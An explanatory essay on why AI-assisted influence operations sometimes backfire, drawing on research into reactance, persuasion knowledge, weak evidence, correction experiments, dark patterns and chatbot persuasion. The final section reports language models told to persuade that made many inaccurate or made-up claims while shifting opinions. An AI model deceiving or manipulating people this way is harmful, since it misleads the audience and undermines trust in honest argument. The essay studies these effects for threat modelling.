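# When AI-assisted manipulation backfires, and what that means for threat models

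## What backfire means and why it might happen

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to change what a population believes or does. Governments, political parties, companies and contractors run such operations. Their older tools are fake accounts, forged documents, sham news sites and paid commentators. They now also use AI systems to write and translate posts, create fake personas and talk with readers.

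Some attempts at AI-assisted manipulation persuade people, others persuade nobody, and a few backfire, either by moving their audience further from the attacker's goal or by bringing attention and sympathy to the person under attack. This matters when judging how dangerous AI is in the hands of a propagandist. Analysts usually start from a threat model, a structured account of who might cause harm, by what steps, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A threat model of influence operations includes a step in which a message reaches people and changes their minds. If that step sometimes has the opposite effect to the one intended, the expected harm is different, and the list of AI abilities worth guarding may be too.

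### Four outcomes that share a name

Journalists and researchers use "backfire" for several different results, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. A coastal town is about to vote on a desalination plant. A firm that sells water by tanker will lose its business if the plant goes ahead, so it hires a contractor to stop the plant. The contractor uses a language model to run 300 accounts that pose as residents. The accounts post that the plant will poison the bay and that Marta Lind, the councillor who proposed it, took bribes. Before the campaign, 52% of voters support the plant.

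If 52% still support it afterwards, and would have done so anyway, the contractor's campaign had a null effect, which is a failure but not backfire. If the campaign itself pushes support up to 56%, that is backfire on the issue, because the audience has moved away from what the attacker wanted. Support might also have risen for other reasons, so showing that the campaign caused the rise requires a comparison with people who never saw the posts.

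Suppose instead that voters learn who paid and stop buying from the tanker firm. This is source backlash, in which the audience turns against the messenger, whether or not it changes its view of the message. A voter can despise the firm and still worry about the bay. If people who had never heard of Marta Lind look up her proposal and send her money, that is amplification of the targeted view, in which the attack brings attention or sympathy to the thing it was meant to weaken. Each outcome needs its own measurement, because a poll about the plant will miss a boycott of the firm, and a jump in searches for Lind's name doesn't show how anyone will vote.

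The contractor might instead do the job badly. Residents notice that dozens of accounts use the same odd phrase and post at four in the morning, and the local paper runs the story. A poll finds support for the plant at 52% and Lind's approval unchanged. The attacker has wasted money, and the target is no better or worse off. But the town's online forum, where people used to share flood warnings and news of school closures, fills with accusations that neighbours are bots. A few real opponents of the plant, who had a fair point about the discharge pipe, stop posting. The same campaign fails for the attacker, changes nothing for the target and harms the public, so someone who records only the failure will miss the harm.

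An experiment can find source backlash without testing whether people's views on the issue changed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side that planned to contact people, either to inform or to persuade them, using either a human campaigner or a chatbot. Persuasive intent and the use of AI each lowered ratings of the sponsoring organisation by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody in the study talked with a campaigner or a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure opinions on the issue. They found damage to the reputation of a sponsor that admits to using AI and to wanting to persuade, which covert operators take care not to do.

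### Reactance

The opposite combination, in which people move away from a view but think no worse of the person who pressed it on them, comes from early work on reactance. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that follow when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, originally as a claim that people who lose a freedom are motivated to get it back.

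Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe reactance theory as a sequence. A person must first believe she is free to choose some behaviour or opinion, which means knowing about the option and feeling able to take it. Then something removes the option, as a ban does, or puts pressure on it, as an attempt at persuasion does. This threat arouses reactance, which is stronger when the threat is severe or the intent to persuade is obvious. Finally, she tries to restore the freedom. The direct way is to do or believe the forbidden thing, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. She can also encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever made the threat. The restricted option often becomes more attractive to her as well. The theory therefore covers backfire on the issue, source backlash and part of amplification, but it does not predict which of them will occur.

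*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) reports an experiment that isolates the issue. Women studying psychology at Duke University came in pairs, expecting to write five short essays. Each believed that her partner would choose the side they both had to argue. Each then received a note, supposedly from her partner, naming the side she already favoured. For a third of the students, the note stated this as a preference and asked whether it was all right. For the rest, it announced a decision. Half of those who received a decision expected their partner to decide only for that essay, and the other half expected her to decide for all five.

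The students then rated their own opinion again on a 31-point scale. Those whose partner had asked politely moved 1.4 points further towards the view they already held. Those who expected a single order hardly moved. Those who expected five orders moved 4.2 points away from their own earlier opinion, although the order was to defend it. The one-order and five-order groups had read the same words, so the difference came from how much of their freedom they thought was threatened. All the groups rated the partner about equally likeable and competent.

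The result is clean, but the study was small, with 90 students in the analysis giving their opinions on one issue, federal aid to church schools. The note also contained no argument, while real propaganda usually does. Sensenig and Brehm expected reactance to weaken persuasion more often than reverse it, because a message may carry persuasive information, its source may look expert, and the reader may not care enough about the issue to value the freedom to disagree. Reactance can be pictured as a push against the message's pull. A weak push reduces the attacker's gain, a stronger one can cancel it, and readers move away from the message's position only if the push is stronger than the pull.

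Reactance theory was hard to test for decades because researchers inferred reactance from the result it was meant to explain, which was people moving away from a message's position. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen measured the state itself. They compared four models of reactance, and the best-fitting one treats it as anger and negative thoughts so intertwined that they work as a single response. The thoughts are largely counter-arguments, the objections a reader makes silently while reading. In this model, controlling language leads people to perceive a threat, which produces anger and counter-arguing, and these reduce persuasion.

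Later work mostly supports the chain. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that controlling language increases both anger and negative thoughts, and that both are associated with less persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages and found broadly similar results, though the studies differed a good deal. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the last link, from reactance to lost persuasion, was consistent but fairly weak. A message can also become less persuasive without backfiring. For example, reactance might reduce the number of people it persuades from five in a hundred to three.

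A few words can be enough to trigger reactance. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people tell a chatbot about a plan such as eating a large pizza. A chatbot that answered with "you should not" provoked more reactance than one that suggested an alternative and acknowledged the person's right to choose. A language model can easily phrase advice as a polite suggestion, so an operator who lets one write the posts may avoid this trigger without knowing about it.

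### Persuasion knowledge

Reactance begins with a feeling of pressure, but a reader can also resist a message that puts no pressure on her, because she recognises what it is for. Persuasion knowledge, an idea from consumer research, is what people know about persuasion tactics and use to recognise and resist them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had left out the audience's understanding of what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this understanding as a kind of literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

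In this model, a message changes meaning when you recognize it as a persuasion tactic. Suppose a shop assistant says that a coat suits you, and you take it as an opinion. Then you remember that the assistant works on commission, so you see the compliment as a sales technique and have to decide how to respond. You may discount it, walk out, or conclude that the assistant is only doing a job and buy the coat anyway. Friestad and Wright called this coping, a wider term than resistance, and they expected people to use what they notice to refine their opinions of the product and the seller.

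In practice, people usually respond less favourably to a seller when they recognise a persuasion tactic. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on what happens when a publisher discloses that an advertiser paid for an article or post. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise the advertising and to resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another pooled analysis, found the same general tendency, but the results varied considerably between studies, as one would expect if people sometimes recognise a tactic and do not mind it.

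Recognizing an attempt to persuade also takes some effort. According to the online course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people infer a motive to persuade more readily when they can easily bring such motives to mind and when they have mental capacity to spare. Someone scrolling through a feed on a crowded train may meet neither condition, and so may miss the attempt.

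Backlash against an advertisement can damage the brand's reputation, but the operator of a covert campaign can discard a fake account and quickly open another. Backlash hurts the attacker only if the audience connects the account with whoever is behind it, and audiences can connect it with the wrong people. In the invented town, residents who see through the fake accounts but never learn about the tanker firm may well blame the plant's honest opponents.

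Backfire can also happen more slowly. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied what he called inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports that people in this research resisted later appeals better if they had first met weak forms of an argument against their view. A clumsy campaign with a null effect this year could therefore make the same audience harder to persuade next year, when the operator returns with a better one. It can also make them easier to persuade, since people may remember a claim after they have forgotten why they distrusted it.

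### A weak argument as evidence against the claim

Backfire doesn't require the anger or suspicion described so far. A person who reasons correctly and only wants to know the truth can hear an argument for a claim and believe the claim less as a result.

Take someone who thinks it as likely as not that the desalination plant will poison the bay, a probability of 0.5. A speaker who opposes the plant, and who has plainly studied it, sets out the case. She reckons that if the claim were true, there would be a 0.3 chance that such a speaker had only weak arguments to offer. If the claim were false, the chance would be 0.6, since good evidence for false claims is harder to come by. She listens, and the arguments are all weak. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new belief:

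(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 1/3

Her belief in the danger has fallen from 0.5 to a third. Each argument may have weakly supported the danger, but her belief fell because the speaker offered nothing better, and someone in that position would have had stronger arguments and used them if the danger were real. The fall depends on weak arguments being less likely if the danger is real (0.3) than if it isn't (0.6). If the speaker were a passer-by who knew nothing about desalination, weak arguments would be equally likely either way, and her belief would stay at 0.5.

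Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, derived a condition of this form and tested it with a letter of reference. They showed 95 students at Cardiff University an application to study mathematics from a boy called James. Some students then read a remark that James was punctual and dressed smartly, written by the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his final school years. Their ratings of his suitability fell. The same remark from a tutor who saw James once a term had no reliable effect. When the mathematics teacher had first praised James's ability, the remark raised the ratings slightly, because the reference no longer left out his ability in mathematics.

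The students also estimated how likely the referee would be to leave out mathematical ability if James had it, and if he did not. Of the 62 who read only the weak remark and gave estimates, including those whose referee was the tutor, 58 gave numbers that meet the condition for a fall. The other four showed no fall, which is consistent with the explanation. But because nearly everyone met the condition, it cannot do much to explain why some students reacted and others did not.

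Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied that difference in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. In their game, a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick supports "longer" because six is more than five. But if this contestant always reveals the longest stick, the other four are at most six inches, and if they are spread evenly between one and six, the average of all five is about four.

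The main parameter in their model, β, represents how strongly the judge thinks the contestant is trying to persuade. The judge assumes that the chance of revealing a given stick is proportional to how convincing that stick would be to a naive observer, raised to the power β. At β = 0, the judge assumes the contestant picks at random, and a six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer". As β grows, the judge assumes that a contestant who had a longer stick would almost surely have shown it, so more sticks count as evidence against "longer". At very high values, even an eight-inch stick can lower the judge's belief in "longer".

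The researchers first asked people which stick they would expect each contestant to show, and then put them in the role of the judge. Of the 723 who completed the task, 485 expected the strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, they moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 expected contestants to hold something back, and their average stayed at 50.1. The rational account requires this difference between the groups, which accounts without social reasoning do not predict. However, people's own answers determined their group, so some other difference between the groups, such as effort, could be responsible. In the formal comparison of models, Barnett and colleagues' preferred version scored best, but only by about three points, and each score had a standard error of around nine.

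A rival explanation does not involve the speaker. In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, who named the weak-evidence effect, asked people how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buyers of such cars. They gave lower estimates, although other people who judged that statement by itself considered it evidence in favour. Brown University (2011) reported that the effect survived when money was at stake, with people less willing to bet on the outcome after reading weak supporting evidence. The researchers' explanation was that people given one weak cause think about it and neglect the better ones they would have come up with themselves. That neglect is an error, whereas the listener at the desalination meeting made none, but both processes could be at work in the same person.

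Even when backfire is rational, a listener cannot expect in advance that a speech will push her away from its conclusion. With the same numbers, suppose she hears a strong argument whenever the speaker is not reduced to weak ones. A strong argument raises her belief to 0.35 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.64. Before the speech, she gives a 45% chance to hearing weak arguments and a 55% chance to hearing a strong one. The average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by those chances, is exactly 0.5, her starting belief. Weak arguments can lower her belief in this way only because a strong one would have raised it.

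The speaker's prospects depend on the truth. Someone arguing for a false claim gives a weak argument 60% of the time and leaves this listener's belief in the claim at about 0.45 on average, slightly lower than if he had said nothing. Now suppose an AI system finds impressive arguments for false claims as easily as for true ones, so that the chance of a weak argument for a false claim drops to 30%. While the listener still judges by her old expectations, the liar leaves her at about 0.55 on average. Once she learns what the system can do, she can no longer learn anything from an argument's strength, so she stays at 0.5 whatever she hears. The liar then gains nothing by arguing, and an honest speaker can no longer persuade her with strong arguments that used to count.

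### Suppression and attack as advertising

Anger, suspicion and inference all affect people who have received the attacker's message, but an attack can also change who hears about its target. The best-known form is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look at it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial photo of her Malibu house, one of thousands of photos in an archive of the California coast. Hardly anyone had looked at the photo before news of the lawsuit drew hundreds of thousands of people to the archive. The writer Mike Masnick named the effect after her two years later.

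For suppression to backfire, people must notice the attempt, still be able to get a copy, and have a reason to want it. One reason may be reactance, the tendency to find something more attractive when it is restricted. People may also infer that if a powerful person goes to some trouble to hide a document, it probably contains something worth hiding. An attack that suppresses nothing can backfire in a similar way, because denouncing Marta Lind three hundred times also spreads her name.

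The effect should be largest for obscure targets, because an unknown councillor has far more attention to gain than a president. More attention need not mean more agreement, since some of the people who look up Lind's proposal will dislike it. The well-known examples are also a biased sample, because people don't hear about suppression that works.

### When each account expects backfire

The accounts are compatible, and one clumsy campaign could set off several of them at once. They differ in the conditions they require.

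| Account | Conditions under which it expects a reversal | What the audience has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | The message is controlling, the issue matters to the reader, and the arguments are too thin to outweigh the irritation | Pressure on their freedom to decide |
| Persuasion knowledge | The reader has attention to spare and finds the tactic improper; the source suffers first, the issue only sometimes | The tactic or the motive |
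| Weak evidence, as inference | The source seems well informed and eager to persuade, yet offers little | The source's agenda, and the gap where better evidence should be |
| Weak evidence, as neglect | The reader would have thought of better reasons unaided | Nothing |
| Attention | The target was obscure and remains easy to find | The attack or the attempt to suppress |

Reactance theory also predicts which readers will react. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, while people who felt uncertain reacted no worse to it than to a supportive message. If the same holds in politics, committed partisans should be the most likely to react against a controlling message, and undecided people, whom an operator usually most wants to reach, should be the least likely.

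Every row of the table except neglect depends on somebody noticing something. Detectability is the probability that a person exposed to an attempt recognises it as manipulation. It is low for good forgeries and high for crude manipulation, whose intent, falsity or artificial origin is easy for its audience to see. People can also notice a source's agenda without detecting any deception. Viewers of a state broadcaster know its agenda, so they can draw the inference from weak evidence every evening. Posing as a neighbour in the town forum helps protect an attacker from that inference as well as from exposure, because people don't expect a neighbour to have the best available evidence on seawater chemistry. A neighbour's weak argument therefore passes at face value, much as the remark from James's tutor did.

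A campaign can also split its audience. If half the readers see through it and turn against its message while the other half believe it, the average opinion may not move, and a poll will then show no effect even though both groups changed their views. The evidence also depends on noticing, because researchers can study an operation only after somebody has spotted it. On most of these accounts, the operations that people spot are the most likely to have backfired.

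## Experiments on messages written by people

Much of the experimental evidence on backfire comes from research on corrections, in which people read that something they believe is false. Propagandists usually want to deceive people rather than inform them, but like fact-checkers, they often give unwelcome messages to people who already have a view. If such messages regularly pushed people the other way, many propagandists would be strengthening the views they want to weaken.

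### The rise and fall of the "backfire effect"

The idea that corrections backfire became famous through experiments on American students in 2005 and 2006. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim. All of them then rated their agreement with the false claim on a five-point scale, so the experiments measured factual beliefs rather than opinions about a policy or the newspaper.

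In the first experiment, 130 students read President George W. Bush's defense of the invasion of Iraq. Some also read a correction, which described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the invasion began. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who didn't read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who did. Among the other students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. The next spring, in an experiment with 197 participants, some read a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Agreement with the claim was 36% among conservatives who didn't read the correction and 67% among those who did.

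In a second version of the Iraq experiment, however, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction about stem cell research had no reliable effect on liberals, the group the researchers expected to resist it. A fifth experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found nothing notable. Corrections backfired in two of the five experiments, yet people often took the finding to mean that all corrections do more harm than good.

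In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same reversal on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. None of the corrections backfired, even on the polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. In an earlier draft covering 36 issues, they had found one case, again on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they worded the correction more simply (Poynter, 2016). Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that the participants were all American, so the results might differ for other attitudes in other countries.

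The political scientist Yamil Velez, interviewed in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2024), gives two possible explanations for the students' reaction. People were still arguing about the weapons at the time, so supporters of the war may have had a motive to defend their belief. Alternatively, the result may have been a fluke.

Experiments on corrections test whether people accept a fact, but propagandists usually want to change opinions, which Guess and Coppock (2018) also measured in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* In each of three experiments, they recorded people's views beforehand so they could analyze separately those who disagreed with the message. In the first, run shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, some of a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs on whether gun laws reduce deaths. In the second, 1,169 people watched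 two videos about the minimum wage. In the third, 686 people read two reports on whether the death penalty deters crime. (The last two counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of corrections to the published article.) The researchers invented the studies they showed people about guns and the death penalty, so those two experiments are closer to disinformation than to fact-checking.

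People mostly moved toward the position they were shown. Supporters of gun control who saw evidence against it became about seven percentage points less likely to favour stricter laws. Opponents of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos supporting an increase rated it 0.77 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than opponents who watched one video from each side. On the death penalty, replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point out of seven among both supporters and opponents. Opinions of the penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and an unreliable 0.23 among opponents. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the message, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero.

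By 2021 Nyhan himself had concluded that backfire was "extremely rare in practice". *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) argues that false beliefs survive because corrections seldom reach the people who hold them, and soon wear off when they do. After Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. Both problems produce null effects, and both can affect a propagandist's messages as easily as a fact-checker's.

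### How an experiment can invent backfire or miss it

Both reversals in the 2010 paper appeared in a small subgroup. If the 33 conservatives in the first experiment split about evenly, each version of the article had 16 or 17 conservative readers. With so few people, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of around 17 points, and it must reach about twice that, 34 points, to pass the usual test of significance. If the true effect were five points, an experiment of this size would nearly always miss it, and any estimate that passed the test would be more than six times too large. Nyhan and Reifler's own test was more sensitive because it used the five-point scale and all 130 students, but significant estimates from small samples are exaggerated in the same way whatever the test.

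Researchers can also divide a sample by party, age, education, knowledge and much else. Suppose a message affects nobody, and someone checks 20 separate subgroups for a reversal. In each of them, the usual test reports a reversal by mistake 2.5% of the time. The chance of at least one false backfire is then

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

In their second Iraq experiment, Nyhan and Reifler found no backfire among conservatives as a whole. They then looked at the eight conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. The estimate leaned towards backfire but wasn't significant, and they wrote that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit". Researchers can prevent most of this problem by committing to a few subgroups before they collect the data.

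Large samples make false backfires less likely, but an average can still hide real ones. If 70 of a message's 100 readers move one point towards it and 30 move one point away, the average shift is 0.4 points towards the message, and a report of the experiment would describe ordinary persuasion. Nobody can identify the 30, because an experimenter never learns what each reader would have thought without the message.

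Backfire can also be checked for indirectly, because if a message pushes people in opposite directions, opinions should be more spread out among those who saw it. Guess and Coppock found no clear sign of this for gun control or the death penalty. In the minimum-wage experiment, opinions were more spread out in one group that had watched a video from each side, but that could also happen if everyone moved the same way by different amounts. The researchers also used a statistical model to predict each person's response from traits such as party and prior opinion. It predicted backfire for about 7% of people when the information favoured a policy and 23% when the information opposed it, but none of these predicted effects was distinguishable from zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports later reruns that put the 7% figure below 3%. These checks make widespread backfire unlikely, though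 they can't rule it out for a minority whose members share no trait that the researchers measured.

Another weakness of survey experiments is that participants are paid to read the message. Outside a survey, a reader who dislikes the first line of a post can scroll past it, and many people avoid political news altogether. A survey with forced exposure cannot show who would have skipped the message or stopped reading. It may record persuasion or anger in people who would normally have stopped before the message affected them, so it overstates how often a message has any effect.

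### A month of posts from the other side

One field experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), did find that people moved away from the views they were shown. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts. Before and after the month, they gave their views on ten policy statements, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

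Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.21). Democrats became very slightly more liberal, though this could easily be chance. The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered all the weekly questions correctly. This is the same effect scaled up, on the assumption that the account influenced only those 53. If people who read only some of the posts also reacted, 0.60 is too high.

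The objection about small subgroups is weaker here because the researchers planned separate experiments for the two parties and predicted in advance that backfire would be likelier among conservatives. The cause of the backfire is harder to establish. The Republicans may have reacted to the arguments, to seeing more politics of any kind, to the women and ethnic minorities whose posts the account shared, or to the political elites who wrote most of those posts. The participants were paid to keep reading, and many might otherwise have ignored the account.

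The result is compatible with the research on corrections because the experiments differ so much. A correction is usually one paragraph about one fact, while these Republicans were offered some 700 posts by their political opponents. A flow of partisan posts from an automated account also looks more like an influence operation than a fact-check does. The outcome would count as backfire if the operator wanted to make Republicans more liberal, but an operator trying to drive the parties apart would have made a little progress.

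### Controlling language

Reactance is one possible reason for the Republicans' response, though Bail and colleagues did not test this. Most experiments on reactance are about health. They compare a message that orders people to do something with one that suggests it, then measure anger, negative thoughts, agreement with the advice and intention to follow it.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 33 studies and found that controlling language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts had a correlation of −0.18. Multiplying the two correlations involving anger gives about −0.05, which corresponds to a loss of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in persuasion. This is only a rough guide, partly because the causation may also run the other way, with people who already reject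 a piece of advice being more likely to get angry at it.

Adding more controlling features, such as orders, to a message may not strengthen the reaction much. According to Petrova, the 35 health studies pooled by Ma and colleagues showed no link between the number of these features and the strength of the reaction. Pictures can have a similar effect to words. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 240 and 259 people, on images in environmental appeals. Features such as facial expressions and contrasting pictures affected how threatened people felt, and feeling more threatened was associated with more reactance and less persuasion. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but the choice of image affected them no more than it affected liberals.

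To tell whether a message backfires, researchers need a comparison group that saw no message, and many studies of controlling language leave one out. Comparing two messages shows only which one is more persuasive. Suppose 40% of people who see no message intend to drink less, compared with 48% of those who see a polite message and 44% of those who see a bossy one. The bossy message is half as effective as the polite one, but it still works better than no message.

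Some researchers had worried that telling conservatives about the scientific consensus on climate change would provoke reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that compared such a message with a control condition. On average, the message moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction, though this average could hide a reversal among the most resistant conservatives.

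### Tricks that succeed and provoke at once

A manipulator may not mind making people angry if enough of them do what he wants. The clearest figures on this trade-off come from research on dark patterns. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) defines these as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, obstruct their choices or manipulate them into acting. In their first experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz surveyed American adults about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for a data-protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. They measured whether people kept the plan.

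One group could simply accept or decline. A second group met mild tricks. The screen recommended accepting and offered only "Other options" as the alternative, and anyone who chose that had to select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. A third group met the same two screens and then, if they still refused, up to three more screens with ten-second countdowns. After those came a last question on which the answer "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan. Strahilevitz (2022), in a presentation of the same name, gives these results:

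| | Plain choice | Mild tricks | Aggressive tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if everyone who quit counts as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey | not given | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Even if everyone who quit counts as a refusal, the aggressive tricks raised acceptance by 26 percentage points over the plain choice. They also raised the share of people who expressed anger from about 6% to 13%. The mild tricks raised acceptance by 14 points and caused almost no extra anger. A company that needed its customers to come back might therefore prefer the mild tricks, even though the aggressive ones would bring in more sales this month.

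The tricks got some people to accept the plan but worsened the mood of those who refused. People who accepted were in no worse a mood than people who had faced the plain choice. One person in nine walked away from the aggressive version, which a forced-exposure survey could not have recorded. The mood question came at the end, so the people who left never answered it, and the survey probably missed some of the angriest.

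In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, some tricks even left participants happier than a plain choice did. This happened when the price was in small grey print and when the screen warned that only three trial memberships were left. A question with a confusing double negative led 33.4% of those who saw it to accept the plan. Only half of those who accepted knew they had done so, and people who don't notice a trick have no reason to resent whoever used it.

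These experiments measured purchases, which people could still cancel, rather than beliefs. A confusing button can't trick a voter who resents a campaign into changing her mind about a desalination plant. But the goal of an influence operation is often an action, such as a shared post, a signature or a donation, and the same trade-off may apply there.

### Reversal on the issue compared with source backlash

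Experiments that include a comparison group that saw no message rarely find that a message moved views on the issue in the opposite direction from the one intended. Source backlash is easier to find. In the political outreach experiment described earlier, a stated intention to persuade was enough to lower ratings of the sponsor, and people who recognise paid content as advertising tend to think less of the brand. The same person can also show one outcome without the other. Nyhan describes studies in which people corrected a factual belief while expressing distrust of the information that prompted the correction.

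The evidence suggests that lost goodwill is fairly common and reversal on the issue is uncommon, but no one can yet put a reliable ratio on the difference. Most experiments on corrections did not ask what people thought of the source, and many experiments on sources did not ask about the issue. The two sets of experiments also used different messages on different people, so they don't give a rate that an analyst could apply to a new campaign.

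The ranking is also based largely on calm messages. Guess and Coppock showed participants graphs, research summaries and explanatory videos, without insults. The researchers suggested that evidence might divide people more in a political fight where each side routinely abuses the other, but left this for others to test.

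## Experiments on messages and conversations produced by AI

A chatbot can answer each person's objections throughout a conversation, which might make it more persuasive than the messages described so far. It might also provoke more resistance, since prolonged arguing puts more pressure on people than a single paragraph does. In the largest experiments, people mostly moved towards the chatbot's position.

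### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

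The models also received different instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from research on human campaigning did worse than this plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the campaigner listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

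Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text, made an even bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power for the initial training would add only 1.6 points. They also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and sent that reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

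The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and its effect on opinions did not reliably change. The test was weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the experiments, settings that produced more falsehoods did not provoke a visible backlash, though someone given 25 claims in nine minutes has little chance to check them.

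People who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further towards its position than the rest. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers estimated an average shift of 15.9 points among all participants and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. Under reactance theory, backfire would be most likely in the second group, although these people also had more room to move towards the chatbot's position. As in other experiments, a minority could have moved the other way despite the average shift.

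*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In August 2025, some participants watched a short video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots. Compared with an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 13.6% of people, against an estimated 5.9% for an advertisement. This comparison is less direct because the advertisement failed to play, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment.

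A chatbot has an advantage over a video of 30 to 60 seconds because it can say more. It wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation. But participants had agreed to take part, and voters who would sit through an advertisement might not spend that long arguing with a chatbot.

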